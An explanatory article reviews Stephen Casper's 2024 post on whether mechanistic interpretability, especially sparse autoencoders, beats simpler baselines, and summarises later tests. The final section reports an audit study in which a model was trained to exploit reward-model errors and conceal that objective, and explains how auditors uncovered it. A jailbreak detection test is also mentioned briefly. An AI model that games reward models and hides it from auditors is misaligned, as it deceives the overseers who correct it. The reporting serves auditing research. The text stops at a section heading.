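# Stephen Casper's "Is mechanistic interpretability about to be practically useful?" and what later tests showed

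## What the post argued and the standard it set

On 11 October 2024 Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, published "EIS XIV: Is mechanistic interpretability about to be practically useful?" on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, websites where researchers discuss AI safety. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Many people in AI safety hope that engineers will use it to find and fix dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing misses. Casper had criticised the field for almost two years, and could name only one result that clearly counted as useful engineering, though it barely qualified. He nevertheless predicted that more such results would follow, probably soon.

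To define "useful", Casper sorted interpretability research into five tiers of rigor and asked that a tool be competitive with other techniques in a fair comparison. Much of the work discussed here, and every forecast in the post, involves a tool called the sparse autoencoder, so an explanation of how it works comes first.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number seldom has a clear meaning. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little.

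A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to undo the overlap. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, or a feature in many papers. Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an encoder turns the activation x into a strength fᵢ(x) for every latent i, with negative values set to zero. A decoder then multiplies each strength by that latent's direction dᵢ and adds everything up, along with a constant, to get a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the average of

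‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

over a large sample of activations. The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which charges for every active latent in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the price.

Take an invented activation with only three numbers, (3.1, 0.9, 2.0), and a dictionary of five latents. The SAE might rewrite it as

2.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.0 × (0, 0, 1) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.1, 0.8, 2.0)

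where the three directions carry the labels "Golden Gate Bridge", "the word bridge" and "famous landmarks". The other two latents, say "neuroscience" and "Rwanda", stay at zero. The reconstruction misses by 0.1 in one place, an error of 0.01. With λ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.55, for a total of 0.56. Dropping "famous landmarks" and strengthening "Golden Gate Bridge" to compensate would lower the penalty slightly but raise the total to about 1.3, so training favours keeping all three.

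Real dictionaries are far bigger. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token. For the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest latent in the largest SAE was for the Golden Gate Bridge itself. The next strongest were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

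The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Researchers can use a latent for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. With an SAE, they fix one latent at a chosen strength and let the model continue. Whether this is useful depends on the downstream task, meaning a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. It also depends on the baseline, the simpler or standard technique that a new tool has to match or beat on the same task. For detection, a common baseline is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of a model's activations. A probe finds only what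 its labels describe. Much of the hope for SAEs is that, because they need no labels, they might find something nobody had thought to look for.

### The complaint behind the post

"EIS" stands for *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve posts that Casper published in 2023 and later extended. In the introduction, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), Casper cites a dataset of 5,199 interpretability papers and complains of a large gap between this research and engineering applications, with engineers working on real alignment problems hardly using the tools. Elsewhere in the series, Casper uses a parable about two researchers repairing a racially biased classifier to argue that a difficult or interesting method deserves no more credit than an easy one that does the same job.

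Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that a lack of tools need not be a bad sign, because a clear plan for reducing catastrophic risk could depend on components researchers were still building. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave the example of a way to handle superposition, without which nobody could properly analyse a language model's circuits. But Greenblatt also thought many people in the field were working from a rough feeling that understanding models had to help somehow. SAEs were the most prominent attempt to handle superposition, so their arrival made Casper's complaint easier to test.

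Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on 21 May 2024. Most earlier SAE research had used much smaller models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large one. Templeton and colleagues found latents for people, countries and bugs in computer code, and others for deception, flattery and biological weapons. Steering with them changed Claude's behaviour in the expected direction. Claude lavished compliments on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" when a latent for flattering praise was set to five times its normal maximum. It described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the latent for the bridge was set to ten times its maximum. Anthropic put a version of this model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announcement, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll if a user asked how to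 spend ten dollars.

Casper responded the same day with *EIS XIII* (2024), praising the experiments but judging that the paper fell short of the predictions Casper had made earlier that month. In Casper's view, the paper offered "streetlight demos" and "cherry-picked proofs of concept", but no evidence that SAEs could compete with other ways of diagnosing or debugging a model. Casper also wondered whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability work better than practical safety did, meaning that the company might be using research to look responsible to the press and governments. In support, Casper cited the breadth of claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", the publicity around each release, and the claim in a policy memo that recent advances had already solved the problem of AI's black boxes.

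Several commenters on *EIS XIII* objected. One blamed Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm the memo came from. Anthropic had never claimed that interpretability was solved. Chris Olah, one of the paper's senior researchers, had told the New York Times that many challenges remained, and the paper has a long section on limitations. (The memo also predated the May paper, so at most it could have drawn on earlier publicity.) Casper called these points basically fair, but still argued that sweeping headlines had helped create the misconception.

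Other commenters defended the experiment itself. They argued that it was worth finding out whether SAEs work on a large model, and that outsiders could run many of the missing comparisons but not this experiment, because they had no access to a model like Claude.

The charge about motives is hard to assess from the outside, and Casper offered little direct evidence for it. The technical complaint is much better supported. Templeton and colleagues themselves wrote that the work did not show any latent to be "actually useful for safety". "No baselines" is slightly too strong, because they did include one small comparison. For a few cases, they built probes from the same handful of examples they had used to find a latent, and steering with the probes mostly failed where steering with the latent had worked. But a probe built from so few examples is a weak baseline, and the researchers left open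 whether the advantage would matter in practice.

### Five tiers of rigor

The October post turned this complaint into a scale:

1. Pontification. Researchers look at their results and assert an interpretation, without testing it.
2. Basic science. They use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and the prediction comes true.
3. Streetlight or toy demos. They accomplish a useful type of task, but on a toy problem, or on a case they chose because the tool already worked there. The name recalls the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.
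4. Useful engineering. They show convincingly that the tool does a useful task better than other machine learning techniques do, or does something that those techniques cannot.
5. Net safety benefit. They show that the useful tool reduces risk more than it helps to make AI systems more capable.

Work can leave tier 1 by confirming a prediction, and tier 2 by doing a task that somebody might want done. Leaving tier 3 is much harder, as an exchange in *EIS XIII* shows. A commenter asked whether Anthropic's steering examples already counted as a practical task. Casper answered that the researchers had found their latents first and then shown the edits those latents made possible. A proper test would start with a list of edits drawn up by somebody else, then compare the SAE with finetuning, ordinary steering and other methods of changing a model. Casper admitted that a fair comparison would be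 awkward to design, because training an SAE takes a great deal of computation up front while each later edit takes little.

Casper therefore put Golden Gate Claude in tier 3, as an impressive edit whose target was chosen to suit the method. He would have preferred a demonstration of unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model, because its target is set independently of the method and there are rival methods to compare against.

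Casper also placed the work of Arditi and colleagues (2024) there. They had shown that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses a request. Another group used this finding to build a training method that makes models harder to manipulate, but the new method did not outperform latent adversarial training, an existing method for training models to withstand disturbances to their activations.

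The tier 3 work that Casper liked best came from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies and the activations of a very small language model, Pythia-70M. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by picking up on gender. The usual remedy needs extra labelled data in which gender and profession come apart. Marks and colleagues did without it. They computed which latents most influenced the classifier, had a person read through those latents and mark the ones irrelevant to profession, and switched the marked latents off. They call the method SHIFT. They then tested it on balanced data, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

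| Classifier | Accuracy on profession (%) | Accuracy on gender (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Rival method (concept bottleneck probing) | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Guessing would give a gender accuracy of 50 percent, so lower is better in that column. With retraining, SHIFT performed almost as well as a classifier trained on the balanced labels.

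Casper admired the design because it resembles real debugging, where the person looking for a fault may not know in advance what it is. The method also beat the experiment's baseline. The experiment stayed in tier 3 because its task involved a known bias in a tiny model. It also lacked a comparison with at least one obvious alternative, deleting the gendered words from the biographies, which researchers tried only later. Researchers still use the task, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to three language models.

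### The disputed case of representation finetuning

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, had suggested to Casper that tier 4 already had an occupant in representation finetuning, a method Potts helped to develop. *ReFT* (2024) takes its starting point from an interpretability experiment called an interchange intervention. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies part of an internal representation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Representation finetuning keeps the operation but replaces the copied value with a learned one. The main variant changes a representation h into

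h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here R picks out a small subspace of the representation, and Wh + b is the new value to write into it. Training adjusts R, W and b until the model gives the right answers on a task, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

The new method did well as engineering. It trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, the standard comparison, which finetunes a model efficiently by learning small additions to its weights. It still achieved the best results on benchmarks of commonsense reasoning, instruction following and language understanding.

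Casper found the argument useful but not convincing, because the method took its inspiration from interpretability but didn't use any specific discovery about how a model works. People can use the learned subspace without understanding what it represents. So tier 4 requires both a win over the baselines and an understanding of the model that contributes to that win. How much it has to contribute is a matter of judgement that the post leaves open.

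Not everyone in the field accepts usefulness as the measure. Atticus Geiger, who also worked on representation finetuning, said in the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* that he would not consider prediction and control the core idea of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers often describe the field as basic science or reverse-engineering. On that view, it is respectable for work to stop at tier 2. Casper agreed that exploratory work is necessary. The disagreement is over how long the field can go without showing practical results when researchers justify it by safety.

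### The chess study that barely reached tier 4

Casper placed only one study in tier 4, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). In it, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, for ideas that human players lack. The study did not involve SAEs or language models. Casper thought it was possibly the most impressive interpretability research to date.

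AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the line it preferred with those along inferior lines. For each candidate concept they then looked for the sparsest vector that scored the preferred line at least as high as the inferior ones at every step. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.)

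Most of the vectors the researchers found were useless for teaching. To filter them, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a given concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. A novelty test then removed 27.1 percent of the rest, keeping only concepts that could be reconstructed better using activations from AlphaZero's own games than using activations from human games.

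Four grandmasters then took part in a three-phase study. Each solved puzzles built around three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The later journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives the raw scores. One player went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, another from 4 to 7, a third from 3 to 5, and the fourth from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. Scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts tested, stayed level on three and fell on two.

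In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, which weakened the opponent's king just enough to justify giving up the queen several moves later. The grandmaster chose a natural developing move instead, and called AlphaZero's idea "clever" after seeing the line.

The result is striking but small. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and note that the first phases may have primed the players to look for stranger moves. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines in ordinary positions, which matters because strong players already learn from chess engines without any interpretability research. The researchers ran that control only on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned considerably more from the selected positions than from random ones.

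Casper's case for tier 4 therefore rests on the idea that this improvement in expert play "may have been hard to achieve in some other way". This test is more lenient than the one Casper applied to SAEs, and "barely" seems accurate.

### Why usefulness was not the last tier

The standard requires a comparison because an engineer with a problem to fix has several methods to choose from. If an afternoon of finetuning removes a behaviour as well as an SAE does, the engineer has no reason to use the SAE. Casper said that the odds in the October post would have been much higher without this condition.

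Tier 5 adds the worry that a tool that lets developers understand and edit their models could also help them build more powerful ones. In a 2023 comment on the sequence's introduction, Casper had been fairly relaxed about this, noting that a tool can be good enough for simple debugging without advancing the state of the art in anything risky. By October 2024 Casper sounded more worried. Casper still expected interpretability to favour defence, because removing a capability with such methods should be much easier than adding one, but had little confidence that the leading AI companies would use the tools only for good, and expected outsiders to have trouble checking. If there were no net benefit to safety, the whole effort would have been "one big waste" from a safety standpoint, however useful engineers found it.

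Casper thought no work had reached that tier, and the post did not predict when any would. Its eight forecasts are about what the next SAE research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI would achieve, and each requires performance competitive with suitable baselines.

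## Tests on tasks with a known target: classifying, steering and unlearning

The clearest test for tier 4 is a task where researchers already know what they want to detect or change, because they can give the SAE and other methods the same examples and compare their scores. Several groups ran such tests within six months of Casper's post, and in most of them a simpler method scored higher than the SAE.

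### Classifying text

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets or text written by ChatGPT. For each task, they recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, on the last token of every text. They ran these activations through an SAE and kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples. They then trained a logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, on those latents alone and compared it with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

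The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the available classifiers would improve results on fresh test data for a practitioner who picks whichever classifier does best on a validation set. This avoided overstating the method's performance, as reporting only the best of many SAEs would have done. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without SAE probes.

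They hadn't expected much improvement there. A probe restricted to meaningful latents has fewer ways to go wrong, so it should help most when the data are poor. In separate experiments, they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 percent, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. In a fourth experiment, on eight datasets, they tested the probes on a different kind of text from the one used in training, and the SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

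In one of those eight datasets, the task was to spot the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 in English, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", described a broader concept than the one it tracked.

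Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. They took each latent's highest value on any token in the text, and did the same with each raw activation number for the baseline. Taking the highest value is reasonable for latents but not for raw numbers, which seldom mean anything individually. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the method on 60 of their datasets. Against a baseline that used only the last token, SAE probes won 19.6 percent of the time, up from 2.2 percent for SAE probes that also used only the last token. Against baselines that could also learn which tokens to weigh, they won 8.7 percent of the time, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on the weaker baseline.

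Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, objects that most such evaluations use clean labels and texts much like the training data, so they may underestimate how well SAEs work in real use. That is a fair worry about benchmarks in general, but it is weaker here because Kantamneni and colleagues tested both bad labels and unfamiliar texts, and SAEs did no better.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

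In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar result on a task closer to safety, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise when a user of Gemma 2 9B was asking for something harmful. Some of the requests came with jailbreaks, text meant to get round a model's safety training.

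The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and harmless ones from the Alpaca collection. A further 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. The team also added prompts that looked harmful but weren't, such as a dangerous request followed by an instruction only to put the text in capital letters. A probe that reacted to alarming words would misclassify these prompts.

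A dense probe, meaning a linear probe on all the raw activations, was nearly perfect on both sets. The best single latent did worse. The original SAEs had been trained on ordinary text, so the team finetuned them on the model's own conversations. The best latent then did much better and sometimes came close to the dense probe, but never matched it. Probes that used 2 to 50 latents did better still. With five or more latents, they were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but less accurate on new ones.

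Smith and colleagues had predicted the reverse. They thought harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts such as danger and violence, and expected a good SAE to have a latent for each. A probe using only a few latents would then be less able than a dense probe to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. They could not tell which part of this reasoning had failed. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, or the SAE may have missed it. Some information was missing from the SAE's reconstruction, since even a dense probe did slightly worse on it than on the original activations.

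The final comparison did not count the SAEs' help in finding a flaw in the training data. While inspecting latents, the team noticed that one of the best at separating the two training collections responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. The team cleaned up this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which helped the dense probe too. They doubted that they would have found the problem with linear probes alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues had caught a similar flaw in one of their own datasets, where the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop. They then showed that the flaw could be found by checking which tokens an ordinary probe responded to most.

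The team decided to give SAE research lower priority and turn to other work, such as comparing models before and after training and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They called the probing results disheartening but said that these alone would not have justified the change. They changed priorities because failures had accumulated in probing, steering and unlearning, and clear wins were scarce. They thought that if SAEs were a real breakthrough in interpretability, it should not be so hard to find a task where they beat the baselines. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour.

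### Steering

For steering, the main comparison is a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), called *AxBench*. Potts and Geiger, who had both worked on representation finetuning, were among them. The benchmark covers 500 concepts, many of them taken from the labels of SAE latents. A method has to make Gemma 2 work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A second language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean,

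3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

so an answer with 1 point for the concept and 2 for each of the others scores 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. This punishes the typical failure of steering, where the model mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence and forgets the question.

Prompting the model to include the concept scored highest, averaging 0.894. Finetuning came second, and SAE steering scored 0.165. The benchmark also tests whether a method can detect a concept in a text. A simple method did best at this, scoring 0.942 against 0.695 for SAEs. It takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the difference as a direction.

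Bad labels may explain part of the SAE's poor showing. If a latent labelled "baseball" actually tracks sports scores, steering with it will fail a test about baseball, however well the latent itself works. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* by matching latents to the tags that users had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. They then chose a separate steering strength for each latent, where Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all. SAE steering still scored below prompting, but on several forums it scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark.

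This is stronger evidence for the latents than for the SAE as a tool. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so they tested only concepts for which the SAE was known to have a good latent. The list of edits therefore still came from the tool, as Casper said of Anthropic's steering examples. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, which suggests that the new concepts were easier, and the LoRA scores came from the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it more for research than for products.

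### Unlearning

Casper had named unlearning as a better demonstration than Golden Gate Claude. In the same month as his post, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried it on small Gemma models in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They wanted to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons, which they measured with 1,273 multiple-choice questions from an existing test. Because a model can guess correctly, they counted only questions it got right under all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 for the first model.

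They began with a single latent for evolution and natural selection. When they set it to zero, the model still correctly answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, with more than 99 percent confidence. The model switched to a wrong answer only when they forced the latent to a negative value, around −20, and even then it answered correctly under 5 of the 24 orderings.

To remove more knowledge, the researchers chose latents that were common in texts about biological weapons and rare in ordinary text, and set 10, 20 or 50 of them to negative values whenever they became active. They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a finetuning method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous material while preserving them on other material. Both methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge, but the SAE method damaged the model's answers on unrelated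 subjects such as geography and US history more than RMU did. It seemed to disturb the prediction of general web text less.

A control experiment makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers used the chosen latents to determine when to intervene, but pushed the activations in a random direction instead of the latent's own. This worked much worse on one model but just as well on the other, where the SAE may have served only to detect when to disrupt the activations. The knowledge also stayed in the model's weights, because the method alters only activations.

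Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the methods of intervening with them would have to change a great deal. Work on such changes continues in *Don't Forget It!* (2025), which argues for conditional clamping, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which pursues the same goal.

### A company that wanted no regular expressions

The best candidate for a success came in December 2024 from Adam Karvonen and colleagues at Tilde Research. Benchify, a software company, was using a language model to write fuzz tests, which check a program by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. It wanted these tests to contain no regular expressions, a compact notation for describing patterns in text. The model kept using them. Marks, in *Sam Marks's Shortform*, called the case the first known application of SAEs to a problem found in the wild, if the result was true. (This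 is Samuel Marks, who led the work on SHIFT.)

Benchify had already tried improving the prompt and asking a second model to rewrite the output. The instructions were so long that fixing one problem in the prompt made the model break another rule. The Tilde researchers found SAE latents for regular expressions and used them to detect when the model began writing one and suppress it. This worked better than probes and steering directions made from labelled examples, and had fewer side effects.

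Marks was impressed but thought there was about a 30 percent chance that the researchers had been unlucky with their labelled examples. Someone skilled at generating training data might have built a better probe. Marks also guessed that larger models would follow the instructions without help. A commenter asked why the team had not used a simpler method, since software can easily detect a regular expression, discard the output that contains it and generate another. Karvonen conceded that the team had not considered this and that it would probably work well. The SAE system never went into production at Benchify.

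The task came from a customer, and Karvonen recognised beforehand that interpretability might help, so the case is neither a toy problem nor a streetlight demo. It could count as tier 4 on the lenient standard that admitted the chess study. But it falls just short of Casper's definition, which requires a convincing win over the alternatives, because a plausible method that needs far fewer resources remained untested.

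### Deleting "he" and "she"

A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, weakened the case for SHIFT, the method Casper liked best in tier 3. It revisited the experiment on professors and nurses, in which SHIFT had switched off 55 latents. Ten of these were right after the model's first step, which looks up each token without processing the sentence, so they could represent little more than individual words such as "she".

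| Method | Accuracy on profession (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, all 55 latents | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, only the 10 word-level latents | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| SHIFT, only the other 45 latents | 84 | 58.5 |
| Deleting gendered words, then training a probe | 93.7 | 89.2 |

Most of the benefit for the worst group came from the ten word-level latents. That suggested an even simpler approach of deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and training an ordinary probe on the remaining text. This probe matched SHIFT with retraining.

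The comparison slightly favors word deletion, because the 93.7 percent comes from a probe on an early layer of the model. On the layer that SHIFT used, deletion reached only 86.5 percent. A practitioner could choose the better layer, though, and would not need to train an SAE. SHIFT still has one advantage, because word deletion requires knowing about the bias in advance, but the experiment did not test this. SHIFT stays in tier 3, and it no longer leads the baselines.

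The same task also became a way to grade SAEs. SAEBench, the field's standard set of tests, includes a measure called spurious correlation removal, which automates SHIFT and records how much of a probe's bias disappears. Chanin (2026) audited this and five other measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. SAEs are hard to grade because nobody knows which concepts a real language model uses. Chanin therefore generated artificial activations from a known dictionary of 16,384 directions, trained 35 SAEs on them, and checked whether SAEs that recovered more of the true dictionary scored better.

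Two measures failed to track SAE quality. At its standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents switched off, better SAEs tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.64. Targeted probe perturbation, a related measure that tests whether switching off latents for one class leaves other classes unaffected, had almost no correlation with quality at its standard setting. On real activations from Gemma 2, scores on both measures could fall as an SAE's training went on. Chanin advises researchers to stop using them.

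The most reliable measure was the one based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. Even that had trouble telling apart variants of the same design. This matters for the reply that newer SAEs would have passed the earlier tests. Kantamneni and colleagues had compared eight designs published between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing, too small to be statistically significant. Without better measures, researchers can easily mistake noise for progress. Chanin also cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which baselines with random directions matched trained SAEs at sparse probing and two other tests. (The audit does not cover SAEBench's unlearning measure, which grew out of Farrell and colleagues' experiment.)

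### What the failures count against

After DeepMind's announcement, Marks argued with Nanda, a co-author of the study, over what the study had shown. Nanda said the early hopes for SAEs had been very ambitious. Researchers wanted SAEs to find unknown concepts, represent each one crisply, and fully explain the activations. If SAEs had done the last two, the probes should have worked better.

Marks disagreed, arguing that even a perfect SAE, with a clean latent for every concept and nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalise better than dense ones. The experiment tested the idea that a classifier becomes more robust when it relies on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Marks therefore saw the result as modest evidence against interpretability in general, more than against SAEs. It was only modest because there had been little reason to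 expect interpretability to help with this task, and Marks thought researchers had shown poor judgement in choosing applications.

Nanda replied that the change of priorities rested on many failures and on known defects of SAEs, such as missing concepts. Nanda would have been satisfied with an SAE that came close to the dense probe, but a large gap meant either that harmful intent was not a real concept in the model or that the SAE had failed to find it. People need to detect harmful intent, so if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the explanation.

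Marks has the better argument about what the probing experiment tested, and the DeepMind team admitted it was less sure than before that even an ideal SAE should win. But some of the evidence does concern SAEs specifically. The "living room" latent that misses French and the information lost in reconstruction are both defects in the dictionary. The distinction matters less by Casper's standard, since the SAE lost the comparison either way.

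Marks conceded that when an obvious method from outside interpretability does as well as an SAE, people should lower their estimate of how much they need interpretability at all. Marks counted an ordinary linear probe as such a method if the user treats it only as a classifier and never examines its direction. By that definition, most of the winning baselines in these studies came from outside interpretability.

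Marks still hoped for a way to oversee a model's reasoning when nobody can collect examples that isolate the part they care about. A model might say what it believes to be true, or what it thinks its human supervisor believes. If the two always agree in the available data, no labelled set can separate them, but someone reading the latents might. Marks attributed only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to cases like this. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common, since a developer prepared to spend heavily on interpretability could put the same effort into creating the missing data. The two apparent successes don't settle the matter, because Marks considered good labels for regular expressions "tricky and annoying" but not impossible to get, and a list of gendered words was enough for the biographies.

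## Audits that search for unknown problems

In an alignment audit, an auditor investigates whether a model has hidden objectives or undesired behaviours. The auditor has no labelled examples of the fault and may not know whether there is one. Simple methods such as probes and prompts beat SAEs at classification and steering, but they lose much of that advantage in an audit, because an engineer has to decide what to look for before training a probe or writing a prompt.

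*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) bases a general defence of SAEs on this difference. In the tests where SAEs did worse than other methods, researchers chose a concept first and then used the SAE to detect it, add it or remove it. In the tasks where SAEs have done well, the goal was to find the concept. The concept can be a familiar one, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it makes people click on a headline.

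Their best evidence is a study in which Movva and others looked for what predicts readers' engagement with news headlines. They trained an SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. They kept the latents that predicted engagement and used a language model to describe each one as a hypothesis to test. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from rival methods, such as prompting a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. A faulty latent does less harm in this kind of work. The "living room" latent that missed French, for example, would still have suggested a hypothesis about living rooms, and researchers could have tested it on the headlines themselves without the SAE.

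This result beats the baselines, but it concerns a collection of headlines rather than a model's behaviour. In work more relevant to safety, Movva and others applied SAEs to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, and found that raters often preferred toxic responses. Peng and colleagues also cite Anthropic's discovery that Claude picks a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, but there was no rival method for comparison. Auditors can also question a model or read its training data, so interpretability methods need baselines for discovery as much as for detection.

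### A model with a planted objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an audit in which the organisers knew the model's hidden objective but the auditors did not. The objective concerned reward models, which are AIs trained to imitate human judgement. Developers train a chatbot partly by rewarding responses that a reward model scores highly.

The organisers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that described these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which had nothing in common with the 47 except that the documents listed them all. The organisers concluded that it had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models. They also trained it never to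 admit to having this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the organisers had trained it. Three had a representative sample of the training data, and the fourth had none. The teams first explored the model freely. The organisers then told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause.

The teams chatted with the model and listed its quirks, such as adding chocolate to a sushi recipe. They asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening of a note presented as hidden for the model to continue, and the model sometimes wrote about taking care not to bring up reward models. All three teams with training data found the documents about reward models, which gave them the full list of biases, but the team without the data failed.

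The best-performing team used an SAE and found the documents in 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The team fed the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched through the active latents. One latent activated most strongly on training documents about reward-model biases.

This astonished Anthropic's researchers at first, because the SAE seemed to have revealed something the model was hiding. Then they used the same sentence as a query for semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query, and it found the documents equally well. The sentence and the documents both discuss AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the SAE may only have matched topics.

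Anthropic argues that SAEs can still do more than semantic search. Suppose an auditor has noticed only that the model puts chocolate in omelettes. Searching the training data with the omelette recipe returns more recipes. But the latents active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward-model biases, and the researchers switched these latents on and off to show that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. Semantic search cannot provide such causal evidence. But the researchers already knew the secret when they made this comparison, so in Casper's terms it is closer to a streetlight demo than to a discovery. Anthropic concluded that the work did not show whether interpretability helps audits in practice. It also warned that there may be no small set of documents that explains a real fault.

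### The same audit on an open model

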